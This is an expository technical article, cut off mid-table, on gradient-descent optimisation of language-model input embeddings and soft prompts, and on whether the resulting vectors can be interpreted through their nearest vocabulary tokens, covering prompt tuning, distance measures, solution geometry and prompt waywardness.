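# Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings in Language Models: Are the Optimised Vectors Interpretable?

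## What is optimised, and what it would mean to read the result

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A tokeniser first splits the input into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training sets these vectors along with the rest of the network. The trained network also accepts other vectors, so one can hold it fixed and adjust its input vectors in small steps by gradient descent until it gives a chosen output. The resulting vectors generally don't match those of any token.

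Some researchers optimise input embeddings to adapt a model to a task with little compute and without retraining it. Others want to find out what a component inside the model responds to. In both cases the result is a set of vectors, and whether a person can understand them matters in practice. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) packs a trained skill into 256 vectors that anyone can attach to a model, and notes that such modules also make it easier to share behaviour that needs a safety evaluation. Someone who receives a module would want to know what it does before attaching it.

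### From tokens to vectors

The model stores its token vectors as the rows of the embedding matrix $E$. This matrix has $V$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of each vector. Row $E_i$ is the token embedding of token $i$. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has $V = 50{,}257$ and $d = 768$, according to the online essay *Sentence Representation with Language Models*.

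Software normally fetches the row by its number. Computing $xE$ gives the same row, where $x$ is a one-hot vector with a 1 in the token's slot and 0 everywhere else. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that the multiplication has a derivative and the lookup does not, which matters for methods that search among real tokens. Someone adjusting the vectors themselves can use any list of $d$ numbers, because the next operation in the network accepts them all. In GPT-2, 50,257 of these lists are token embeddings, and the rest belong to no token.

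The forward pass then runs as usual. GPT-2 adds to each embedding a vector encoding its position in the sequence. These position vectors are constant for a given input length, so an experimenter can add or subtract them as needed. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors and mixes information between positions. At the last position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. These probabilities form the next-token distribution $p_\theta(\cdot \mid e)$, where $e$ denotes the input vectors and $\theta$ the model's weights.

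### The optimisation procedure

In ordinary training $\theta$ changes and the text is given. Here the weights stay frozen and $e$ changes.

1. Choose starting vectors. They can be random noise or the embeddings of real tokens.
2. Run the forward pass and compute a loss $\mathcal{L}(e)$, a single number that is small when the model does what the experimenter wants.
3. Backpropagate: apply the chain rule from the loss back through every layer, down to the input. This yields the gradient $g = \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$, which has one entry for each number in $e$ and points in the direction of steepest increase of the loss.
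4. Move the vectors a little way against the gradient, and leave the weights alone.
5. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

How well the optimised vectors perform can depend on where they start. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared starting from random numbers, from embeddings of common vocabulary tokens, and from embeddings of the words the model was supposed to output. Random starts did clearly worse on the smaller models of Google's T5 family, but the difference disappeared on the largest, which has 11 billion weights.

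Plain gradient descent carries out step 4 as

$$e_{t} = e_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t ,$$

with a fixed step size $\eta$. Most people use something more adaptive. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into steps) whose name comes from "adaptive moment estimation". Adam keeps two running averages for every coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square:

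$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by a correction, $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The update is then

$$e_t = e_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} .$$

Kingma and Ba suggest $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The $\epsilon$ term only prevents division by zero.

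Because the gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update, its overall scale cancels, so multiplying the loss by a thousand leaves the steps practically the same. No coordinate moves much more than $\alpha$ in a single step, except in the rare case where its gradient has been zero until then. After 1,000 steps at the default $\alpha$, a coordinate can have moved by about 1 at most, and by far less if its gradient kept changing sign. Over GPT-2's 768 coordinates, this allows a total distance of nearly 28. How far a vector moved therefore depends partly on the step size and the number of steps, and a report that it hardly moved means little without them.

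Nothing depends on Adam in particular. Lester and colleagues used a relative of it, Adafactor, with a learning rate of 0.3 for 30,000 steps.

### What the vectors are optimised towards

The simplest target is a next-token distribution. The experimenter fixes a desired distribution $q$ and minimises its KL divergence from the model's output,

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = \sum_{y} q(y)\, \log \frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y \mid e)} ,$$

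where the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. If $q$ puts all its probability on one token, the formula shrinks to minus the log-probability of that token. One can, for instance, take a sentence about an animal that barks and adjust its vectors until the model completes it as it would complete a sentence about an animal that neighs. A close variant replaces the output distribution with the output of some intermediate layer. In *Sentence Representation with Language Models* the target is whatever a chosen layer of GPT-2 produces for a real sentence, and the search tries to recover the sentence from noise.

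Often the goal is a behaviour across many inputs, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative. The experimenter then places the same block of $L$ free vectors in every input of a dataset and trains that block on all the examples together. Such a block is a soft prompt. With $P$ for the block, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct answer of $|y|$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t}\right)\right] .$$

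The objective is to make each token of the right answer as probable as possible, on average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, given the soft prompt, the input and the preceding answer tokens. Zhang and colleagues use this form. Lester and colleagues, who developed the method in its current form, used the standard version of the same loss for T5.

A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model. Five vectors for the 11-billion-weight T5 contain 20,480 adjustable numbers. On that model, Lester and colleagues used prompts of 100 vectors to match the results of retraining all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained 256-vector prompts to imitate versions of a model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, programming or multi-step computer tasks. The prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings. Some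 of the reported checkpoints were chosen using the same benchmarks that supplied the scores, which inflates the figure, but the vectors clearly contain a good deal to interpret.

A hard prompt, by contrast, consists only of real vocabulary tokens, whether or not they form sensible text. Every hard prompt has a soft equivalent, namely the embeddings of its tokens, but most soft prompts have no hard equivalent. The best soft prompt of a given length can therefore never have a higher training loss than the best hard prompt of that length. Gradient descent also cannot move directly from one hard prompt to another, because tokens are discrete and it needs values that can change gradually. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a compromise in which the adjustable numbers are scores, one for each vocabulary token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities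 $p_i$, and the model receives the weighted average $\sum_i p_i E_i$. The search still passes through mixtures of tokens, but the weights at least show which tokens each mixture contains.

The remaining kind of target lies inside the model. Let $f_i(e)$ be the activation of one internal unit when the model runs on input $e$, and look for

$$e^* = \arg\max_e f_i(e) .$$

Feature visualisation searches for an input that maximises the activation of a chosen unit in a model, such as a single neuron. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended this search to text. Cardoso and colleagues use the latents of a sparse autoencoder as their units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active directions from a large dictionary. Maximising an activation has no natural stopping point,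 whereas minimising KL divergence is finished when the divergence reaches zero.

Work on images gave people reason to expect that optimised embeddings would be readable. *Feature Visualization* (2017) documents that optimising an image to excite a neuron yields noise without regularisation (a penalty or constraint that favours natural-looking images), and recognisable textures and objects with it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already reported clearer pictures from better regularisation.

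### Reading a vector by its nearest token

A person can look at an optimised image directly, because any grid of pixel values is a picture, but an optimised vector needs a rule for turning it into a word. The obvious rule is the nearest-token reading, which reports the vocabulary token whose embedding lies closest to the vector. Soft prompts occupy the same space as the token embeddings, and Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) observe in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that this makes it tempting to hope they will be easier to interpret than changes to a model's weights.

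"Closest" has at least three meanings in this literature. For an optimised vector $v$, one can pick the token with

- the largest dot product, $v \cdot E_i$, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results;
- the largest cosine, $\dfrac{v \cdot E_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert E_i\rVert}$, which compares directions and ignores lengths;
- the smallest Euclidean distance, $\lVert v - E_i\rVert$, the ordinary straight-line distance.

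They can disagree even in two dimensions with a vocabulary of two tokens. Suppose token A has the embedding $(1, 0)$, token B has the embedding $(3, 3)$, and the search ends at $v = (1, 0.6)$.

| Measure | Token A | Token B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | 0.6 | about 3.1 | A |
| Cosine (larger is closer) | about 0.86 | about 0.97 | B |
| Dot product (larger is closer) | 1 | 4.8 | B |

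The vector sits right beside A but points more nearly towards B, and B is long. Expanding the square shows where length enters:

$$\lVert v - E_i\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert E_i\rVert^2 - 2\, v\cdot E_i .$$

Since $\lVert v\rVert$ is the same for every candidate, Euclidean distance ranks tokens by their dot product with $v$ and their own length. A larger dot product reduces the distance, and a greater length increases it. If all token embeddings had equal length, the three measures would always agree. For example, if B were scaled to length 1 without changing its direction, its distance from $v$ would fall to about 0.31, and B would be the nearest token by Euclidean distance as well.

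The dot product can also misidentify a token's original embedding, before any optimisation. In the toy vocabulary, token A's embedding has a dot product of 1 with itself and 3 with B, so this rule maps A to B. Cosine similarity can make this mistake only if two tokens' embeddings share a direction, and Euclidean distance only if the embeddings are identical. One argument for the dot product is that GPT-2's output layer uses it, with the same matrix $E$, to score the next token. But that layer receives vectors that have passed through the whole network, unlike the optimised vectors.

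Researchers have not settled on one measure of how close an optimised vector is to a token. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity, and Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used the dot product in *Prompt Waywardness*. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* multiplies the vector by the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix, the closest available approximation to reversing the embedding lookup, and reports the token with the largest entry. A statement that a vector "is closest to" a word is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

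### Four senses of "interpretable"

Even with the measure fixed, people who ask whether an optimised vector is interpretable may be asking different things:

1. Does the vector name a token?
2. Does that token, or the text that a row of such vectors spells out, faithfully describe what the vectors do?
3. Can anyone put the vector into words by some other route?
4. Does the vector reveal what a part of the model detects?

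Having a nearest token is the weakest test of whether a vector is interpretable, because even a random vector has one. Claims based on nearest tokens therefore need a control. Lester and colleagues compared trained vectors with random ones and found that only the trained vectors had nearest neighbours that formed families of related words. Even so, a vector's nearest token may only reflect where the optimisation started. Zhang and colleagues found that across six models, 84–100% of soft-prompt vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one, although in five of the six the vectors had moved far from it, to a median cosine of 0.25–0.34. This is probably because unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a cosine of 0.3 with one token can easily be higher than the cosine with any other.

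Faithfulness requires a link between the text and the behaviour. Lester and colleagues described the ideal as natural language that states the task clearly, prompts the model for a result, and makes it easy to see why the model responded as it did. Khashabi and colleagues asked whether projecting each vector in a continuous prompt to its nearest token produces text that describes the problem the prompt solves. One test is to convert the tokens back into their embeddings, run the model on those, and see whether the behaviour survives, which it sometimes does. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that in a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement. When the experimenters removed an object's name from the query, so that the trained vectors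 had to stand in for it, the nearest image patches showed that object.

A string of tokens can pass the substitution test by having exactly the right effect on a model and still mean nothing to a person. This is why the definition of a hard prompt does not require the text to make sense. A faithful reading must have the same effect as the optimised vectors and a meaning from which a human reader could have predicted that effect.

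A vector that cannot be read as a row of tokens may still be verbalised, meaning that the model itself or a second model describes it in ordinary language. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts of 20 vectors into text, then gave the original model the text in place of the vectors. On average, the text kept 32% of the soft prompt's performance. This test, called plug-in evaluation, is stricter than asking whether the description is true.

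A correct description of an optimised vector can be nearly useless as a replacement for it. Zhang and colleagues studied a soft prompt that made a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a version of itself better trained in mathematics. The prompt closed 86.8% of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. It made tokens such as "But", "Check" and the question mark more likely, and tokens such as "So" and "Thus" less likely. In plain English, the vectors make the model check its intermediate results. Yet written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1% of the gap. The researchers conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that words could express. A few failed instructions for one prompt cannot establish that, since some longer or stranger text might do better.

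When an input is optimised to find out what a part of the model detects, the input is a tool for studying the model. An unreadable input can activate a unit strongly without showing the experimenter what the unit detects. An interpretation succeeds if it correctly predicts how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from an image network. The optimised picture for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the search had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes and one curved upward, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

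## Many input vectors produce the same output

Pena (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, started from the prompt "The animal that says bark is a ____" and used gradient descent to adjust its input vectors until a model filled the blank as it would for an animal that says "neigh". Replacing the embedding of "bark" with the embedding of "neigh" would have produced exactly the right output, but the search ended at a different vector, which still read as "bark".

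The study is an informal blog post by one author, and it gives many of its results only as plots. But some geometry and a count of dimensions explain much of what Pena saw, and neither depends on the post.

### From "bark" towards "neigh"

Pena used ModernBERT-large, a model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. It has 28 layers and 395 million weights, with vectors of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens, 83 of them unused (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*). The target was the distribution the model itself predicted for the "neigh" prompt.

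Before optimising anything, Pena computed a single gradient to see whether it pointed anywhere meaningful. It was largest at "says", "dog" and "animal", which looked encouraging, although "dog" does not occur in the prompt printed in the post. Pena then searched the vocabulary for embeddings that pointed the same way as the gradient, and for tokens that lay in the gradient's direction from "bark". To Pena's disappointment, both searches returned the same tokens. A sign error may explain this result. The post describes the gradient as pointing towards a smaller difference between the two distributions, but the printed code computes the plain gradient of the loss, which points towards a larger one. Unless Pena reversed the sign somewhere, both searches used the opposite of the intended direction.

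The gradients were also almost perpendicular to the embeddings they belonged to, with cosines of about −0.01. ModernBERT's architecture practically guarantees this. Warner and colleagues placed a LayerNorm directly after the embedding layer. This operation subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides by their spread. Doubling an input vector therefore changes nothing downstream, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For any one input vector $e$ and any positive number $a$,

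$$\mathcal{L}(a e) = \mathcal{L}(e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \left.\frac{d}{da}\mathcal{L}(ae)\right|_{a=1} = e \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L} = 0 .$$

The right angle would appear whatever the sentence was about.

Pena then ran Adam. The loss fell quickly and the model's top predictions changed to those for "neigh". After 500 steps the "bark" vector had moved about 0.8, while "neigh" lies about 2.5 from "bark". Its nearest token was still "bark", by both cosine and Euclidean distance, and remained so after 10,000 steps. But the vector had moved more in the direction of "neigh" than of any other token, with a cosine of about 0.3 between its movement and the direction from "bark" to "neigh".

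These three numbers fix the triangle. Writing $v$ for the optimised vector,

$$\lVert v - E_{\text{neigh}}\rVert^2 = 0.8^2 + 2.5^2 - 2(0.8)(2.5)(0.3) = 5.69 ,$$

so the vector ended about 2.4 from "neigh", barely closer than it began. Of the 0.8 it travelled, 0.24 was progress towards "neigh" and the rest was sideways. To be nearer to "neigh" than to "bark" it would have had to cross the halfway plane between them, 1.25 along the line. On the same heading that means travelling about 4.2, more than five times as far as it went. The same geometry applies to every token. A vector that starts on a token embedding and moves 0.8 keeps its nearest token unless some other token lies within 1.6 of the start.

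If the other words in the prompt also kept their nearest tokens, the optimised input still reads "The animal that says bark is a ____", but the model gives the answer it would give for "neigh". A person can understand this nearest-token reading, but it misrepresents the input's effect on the model.

### Whether a cosine of 0.3 is remarkable

Pena called the heading towards "neigh" "nothing astonishing". A cosine of 0.3 does look small, since it corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, though, two random directions have a cosine that averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03. The best match among $V$ random directions is roughly

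$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 50{,}368}{1{,}024}} \approx 0.15 ,$$

and this formula slightly overstates the expected value. So the heading was at least twice as good as the best match that chance would produce, and nearly ten standard deviations from zero.

But real embeddings are spread unevenly, which makes high cosines more common. In *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*, Rami projected the model's roughly 50,000 input embeddings onto a plane in three ways and found visible structure. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) report that GPT-2's embeddings of very common words crowd into a dense region where many point in nearly the same direction. If the directions from "bark" to the other tokens effectively filled only about 200 dimensions, chance alone would produce a best match with a cosine of around 0.3.

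The direction in which the vector moved identified the correct token out of 50,368, which is harder to explain away than the size of the cosine. In this example, the vector's displacement contained information about the target that its position did not. This is only one example, and Pena calls it contrived and something of an outlier compared with the 64 that followed. A useful control would have been to change the target to the distribution for "meow" and check whether the vector then moved towards "meow", but Pena reports no such test.

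### Random starting points and a second model

Across the 64 examples, the divergence from the target approached zero and the distance travelled typically levelled off. Pena also checked whether the search had concentrated on particular words, but every token's vector had moved by roughly the same amount. This may be due more to Adam than to the model. Because the gradient's scale cancels out of Adam's steps, a word that hardly affects the output can move as far as the word that affects it most. Plain gradient descent would have moved "says" much further than a word with a small gradient.

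Small movements in each word's vector add up across the sentence. The prompt has seven words besides the blank. If gradient descent moved each of their vectors by 0.8, it moved the whole input by $0.8\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.1. The readable solution, swapping "bark" for "neigh", moves the input by 2.5. Gradient descent would then have moved the input almost as far, but spread the distance over seven vectors so that each stayed closest to its original token.

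Pena next replaced the input embeddings with random points, drawn from an ellipsoid fitted to ModernBERT's real ones, and optimised from there. The loss again converged every time, and no vector changed its nearest token. Those tokens were arbitrary to begin with, because the starting points were random, so they were still arbitrary when the model was producing the desired output.

An update to *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* repeats the random-start experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Pena optimised 64 random "sentences" of varying lengths towards the next-token distribution for "The animal that says 'neigh' is a". The mean KL divergence fell below 0.01 in under 1,000 steps. Since KL divergence is never negative, every run must have been below 0.64, so none failed badly.

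This time the nearest tokens did change, to other nonsense. Pena found this puzzling, because the vectors had moved only a short way compared with the typical distance between tokens, and nearly every coordinate had moved by less than 0.02. But Llama-3.2-1B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so a shift of 0.02 in each would add up to a distance of 0.9. The typical distance between tokens is also the wrong comparison for a random start. A vector that starts on a token is much closer to that token than to any other, but a random point in high dimensions tends to be almost equally far from a great many tokens, so a small move is enough to change which one is nearest.

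ModernBERT is the exception, since its random vectors kept their nearest tokens. A few tokens with unusually short embeddings may have been nearest to almost every random point, because Euclidean distance favours short embeddings when the dot products are all close to zero. ModernBERT's 83 unused tokens are plausible candidates. Counting the different tokens in the readings would test this explanation.

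### Why solutions are so plentiful

Suppose the input consists of $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. The model computes its prediction from the final state at a single position, which is the blank in ModernBERT and the last token in GPT-2 or Llama. That state is one vector of $d$ numbers. As far as the prediction is concerned, the frozen network is therefore a function

$$F: \mathbb{R}^{nd} \to \mathbb{R}^{d} ,$$

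and an input reproduces the target whenever $F(e) = h^*$, where $h^*$ is the final state behind the target distribution. This is a system of $d$ equations in $nd$ unknowns.

For example, a toy network might simply average its two input vectors, $F(e_1, e_2) = (e_1 + e_2)/2$. It produces the output $h^*$ for any choice of $e_1$, as long as $e_2 = 2h^* - e_1$. The solutions therefore vary along $d$ free directions, and few of them, if any, consist of two embeddings of real tokens.

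A transformer, the type of network behind all the models here, is not linear. But it is smooth, which is all the argument needs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove for models of the GPT type that the final state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Near a solution, small changes in the input then change the final state approximately linearly, through the matrix of derivatives $DF$, which has $d$ rows and $nd$ columns. Call the solution regular if those rows are linearly independent. The implicit function theorem then says that the solutions around it form a smooth surface of dimension

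$$nd - d = (n-1)d .$$

For ten vectors of 1,024 numbers, 9,216 of the 10,240 directions are free. The surface is larger if the rows of $DF$ are dependent throughout the neighbourhood, since there are then fewer independent constraints, or if several final states give the same distribution. Anyone who stops at a small positive loss also accepts a layer of inputs around the surface.

Some of these directions come from ModernBERT's LayerNorm. Rescaling an input vector, or adding the same number to all its coordinates, doesn't change what the rest of the network receives. This gives two free directions per vector, or 20 of the 9,216 for an input of ten vectors. Rescaling alone can change which token is nearest by Euclidean distance.

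The count holds only if at least one solution exists. The model can't produce most distributions over the vocabulary, because a distribution assigns a probability to each of 50,368 tokens and the input has only 10,240 adjustable numbers. But the model had already produced Pena's target distribution from a real sentence, so at least one exact solution exists when the optimised input is the same length as that sentence. There is no such guarantee for the Llama runs of other lengths. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines the general question of whether every output has an input that produces it. It analyses the network block by block, because if every block has this property, so does any network built by chaining them together.

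### Real sentences do not share outputs

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in GPT-type models, two different token sequences nevertheless almost surely lead to different final states. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight settings with measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because weights can be constructed by hand that give the two sequences different states. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent cannot move the weights into it.

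Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for counterexamples. They compared the final states of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tried. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from final states to output distributions, the kind of target Pena used. These proofs don't cover ModernBERT because its attention runs in both directions.

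So the 9,216 free directions exist only when the input can vary continuously. Real sentences are isolated points in the space, and each lies on a different solution surface. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction. An input generated to reproduce a model's output generally need not resemble the original at all, but if the input has to be real language, the original can be recovered. "Neigh" may well be the only word that gives exactly the right output in that sentence, but nothing directs gradient descent to it, because the search isn't restricted to words.

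If the vectors are unreadable because the optimisation has too many free directions, removing those directions should make them readable. An experiment by Słowikowski and Majewski tests this. They recorded GPT-2's last-layer state at every position of ten-token prompts and tried to recover the text from those states. In GPT-2, the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so they could optimise one vector at a time, with $d$ unknowns and $d$ equations. This leaves next to no free directions. Each search started from zeros or from the embedding of a random token.

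The optimised vectors now ended up close to the embeddings of the real tokens. When the method recovered a token, that token was typically at or very near the top of the list of nearest tokens well before step 300. The standard setting recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and a longer search with a wider final check recovered 97.5%. That check ran up to 10,000 of the nearest candidates through the model to find the one that reproduced the state, so the 97.5% figure does not measure how often the nearest token was right. When the method chose the wrong token, the right one was rarely far down the list. The failures were mostly on words like "the" and "and", whose embeddings are so close together that a tiny residual error is enough to select the wrong one.

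### The argument for unreadability, premise by premise

Pena explains the results by analogy with the training of large neural networks, where there are usually more weights than the data can pin down. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Optimising input embeddings is "overparameterized", which is to say that there are more adjustable numbers than the target requires.
2. A zero-loss solution therefore lies close to every starting point.
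3. There are almost no local minima to get stuck in, so gradient descent reaches a solution from anywhere.
4. The solutions form a vast, connected set.
5. Only a tiny fraction of them have sensible nearest tokens, so there is no reason to expect a readable result.

The dimension count supports the claim of over-parameterisation for any prompt of more than one vector, except when the target fixes a state at every position, because the input then has no surplus dimensions.

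The claim that solutions are close is less well supported. For vectors whose coordinates vary independently with a fixed spread, the typical distance between two points grows with the square root of the dimension. Pena calls closeness uncontroversial for nearly the opposite reason, that all points become close in high-dimensional space. Solutions are close because there are few constraints. Suppose the network were linear, with its $d$ constraints pointing in random directions, and that some solution lay at a distance $D$. The search would only have to cover the part of that distance along the constrained directions. These are $d$ out of $nd$ directions, so they contain on average $1/n$ of the squared length, and the nearest solution is about $D/\sqrt{n}$ away. With ten vectors that is roughly a third of $D$, and with one vector it is the full $D$. In a real network the nearest solution can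 be closer, because small steps in some directions have very large effects on the output.

The evidence that descent rarely gets stuck is quite good for these two models. Every reported run converged, including those from random starts. However, all 64 Llama runs had the same target, which the model produces naturally. Counting dimensions cannot replace this evidence, because a function can have thousands of free directions at its solutions and still have bad local minima elsewhere.

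The count also doesn't show that the input vectors producing the same output form a connected set, which Pena offers as a conjecture. The closest support comes from images. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took pairs of photographs that an image classifier confidently assigned to the same class and blended one into the other. The loss usually rose somewhere along the blend. They optimised the point with the highest loss while keeping it in the plane perpendicular to the line between the photographs. The path through the corrected point then had low loss all the way. The method also connected real photographs to images altered to fool the classifier, although those paths needed several rounds of correction. Producing the right class constrains an input less than producing a complete next-token distribution, so the result makes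 connectedness plausible for language models but doesn't establish it. The direct test would be to try joining the end points of two of Pena's runs in the same way.

Having many solutions doesn't by itself make the optimised vectors unreadable. Most of the solutions may be gibberish, but gradient descent stops at one it can reach from its starting point, and a search that starts from a real sentence tends to keep that sentence's tokens. This is why Pena's "bark" vector has a sensible nearest token. Having many solutions does undermine faithfulness. If inputs near "bark", near "neigh" and near random points can all produce the same output, the nearest token to whichever input the search found is poor evidence of what that input does. Soft prompts trained on whole datasets show the same problem, which is called prompt waywardness.

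### Step size and repeated runs

Pena takes the short distance travelled as evidence about the shape of the loss, but it may partly reflect the optimiser. The post gives no learning rate, and the ModernBERT runs used a hand-written version of Adam, which Pena later called a mistake. A distance of 0.8 spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates is about 0.025 per coordinate. At Adam's default step size of 0.001, that takes 25 steps in a constant direction. If the loss was nearly zero after a few dozen steps, the vector would have stopped at about this distance wherever the other solutions lay. The 10,000-step run doesn't rule this out, because the gradient is almost zero once the loss is.

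Even if this objection is right, a nearby solution exists, because the search found one. A larger step size might have led to another solution further away, with different nearest tokens. Such settings can matter a lot. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, the share of prompts recovered rose from about 14% with 250 steps per token to 84% with 2,000. Their vectors also moved all the way from a random token to the right one, so gradient descent can move embeddings far when no closer vector matches the target.

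Pena did not report whether repeated runs agree. Runs from different random starts end at different points because the vectors hardly move, but their displacements might still have something in common. If a hundred runs from slightly different versions of the "bark" prompt all moved a little towards "neigh" and otherwise in unrelated directions, averaging their displacements would cancel the unrelated parts and leave the movement towards "neigh". The heading of 0.3 makes this worth trying.

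Pena instead added penalties to the loss to make the search prefer readable solutions. One penalised large coordinates, another penalised attention spread thinly over many tokens, and a third penalised distance from the nearest vocabulary token. None of them led to interpretable results. The distance penalty failed because it is zero at every token embedding, including "bark". A vector that starts on "bark" therefore starts with no penalty, and while it stays nearby, the penalty pulls it back to "bark". The Llama code also includes the penalty on large coordinates, at a strength the post does not state, so the Llama runs may not have minimised KL divergence alone.

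## Reading a trained vector by its nearest token

A soft prompt is more constrained than Pena's vectors because it has to help on every example in a dataset, while they had to reproduce only one output for one sentence. Its nearest tokens might therefore reveal more about its task. Early results from 2021 gave this idea some support.

### Families of related words

For each vector in their trained T5 prompts, Lester and colleagues listed the five vocabulary tokens with the highest cosine similarity to it. The five tokens were related in meaning. For one vector they were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and for another "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". They took this as a sign that the vectors were becoming "word-like".

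Some neighbours were also related to the task. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, often had neighbours such as "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. Other neighbours were class labels, the words a model must choose between in a classification task. When a vector started at a label's embedding, that label was often still among its nearest neighbours after training.

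Such a vector may have kept part of its starting point. But labels also appeared when the vectors started from random numbers, typically as neighbours of several vectors at once, and in those runs the labels must have come from training. This is the paper's best evidence that a nearest-token reading can contain something true about the task.

Even so, the prompts made little sense as text. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often shared the same nearest neighbour. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt had excess capacity, or that it was difficult to tie a piece of information to one position during training. They give examples rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how many vectors had a neighbour related to the task.

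A list of task-related words also leaves out the instruction. Someone who finds "positive" and "negative" among the neighbours can guess that the prompt concerns sentiment, but not whether it makes the model report a review's sentiment or reverse it.

### Prompts that do one task and read as another

Khashabi and colleagues proposed that the reading and the behaviour can come apart completely, and named the effect prompt waywardness. Take a model, a dataset and a prompt length $L$. Let $P^*$ be the soft prompt of that length with the lowest training loss, and let $\ell_{\text{test}}$ be the loss on unseen examples. The hypothesis is that there is a small number $\Delta$ such that, for any text $t$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde P$ satisfies

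$$\left|\ell_{\text{test}}(\tilde P) - \ell_{\text{test}}(P^*)\right| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{read}(\tilde P) = t ,$$

where $\mathrm{read}$ replaces each vector with its nearest token by dot product. So one can pick any text at all, including instructions for a contradictory task, and there will be a nearly optimal prompt that reads as that text. The size of $\Delta$ may depend on the model, the dataset and the length, but not on the text.

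To find such prompts, the researchers added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \lVert P_k - E_{t_k} \rVert^2 .$$

The first term rewards good task performance. The second grows with the squared distance between each vector and the embedding of the corresponding token in the chosen text. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary prompt training, and with a very large $\gamma$ the vectors stay close to the text's embeddings and task performance drops. Setting $\gamma = 0.01$ gave a reasonable compromise across datasets and texts. Because the penalty uses Euclidean distance but tokens are read off by dot product, a small penalty makes it likely, but doesn't guarantee, that the vectors read as the chosen text.

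The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks. The researchers collected 62 irrelevant texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each task and text, they started the vectors at the embeddings of the text and trained them for 2,000 steps with the penalty. They then trained a second set of vectors from the same start without the penalty, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

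They scored each reading by its word overlap with the chosen text, using an F1 score that reaches 100% when the words match. The accuracy loss in the table is relative to the prompt trained without the penalty.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Overlap with the text |
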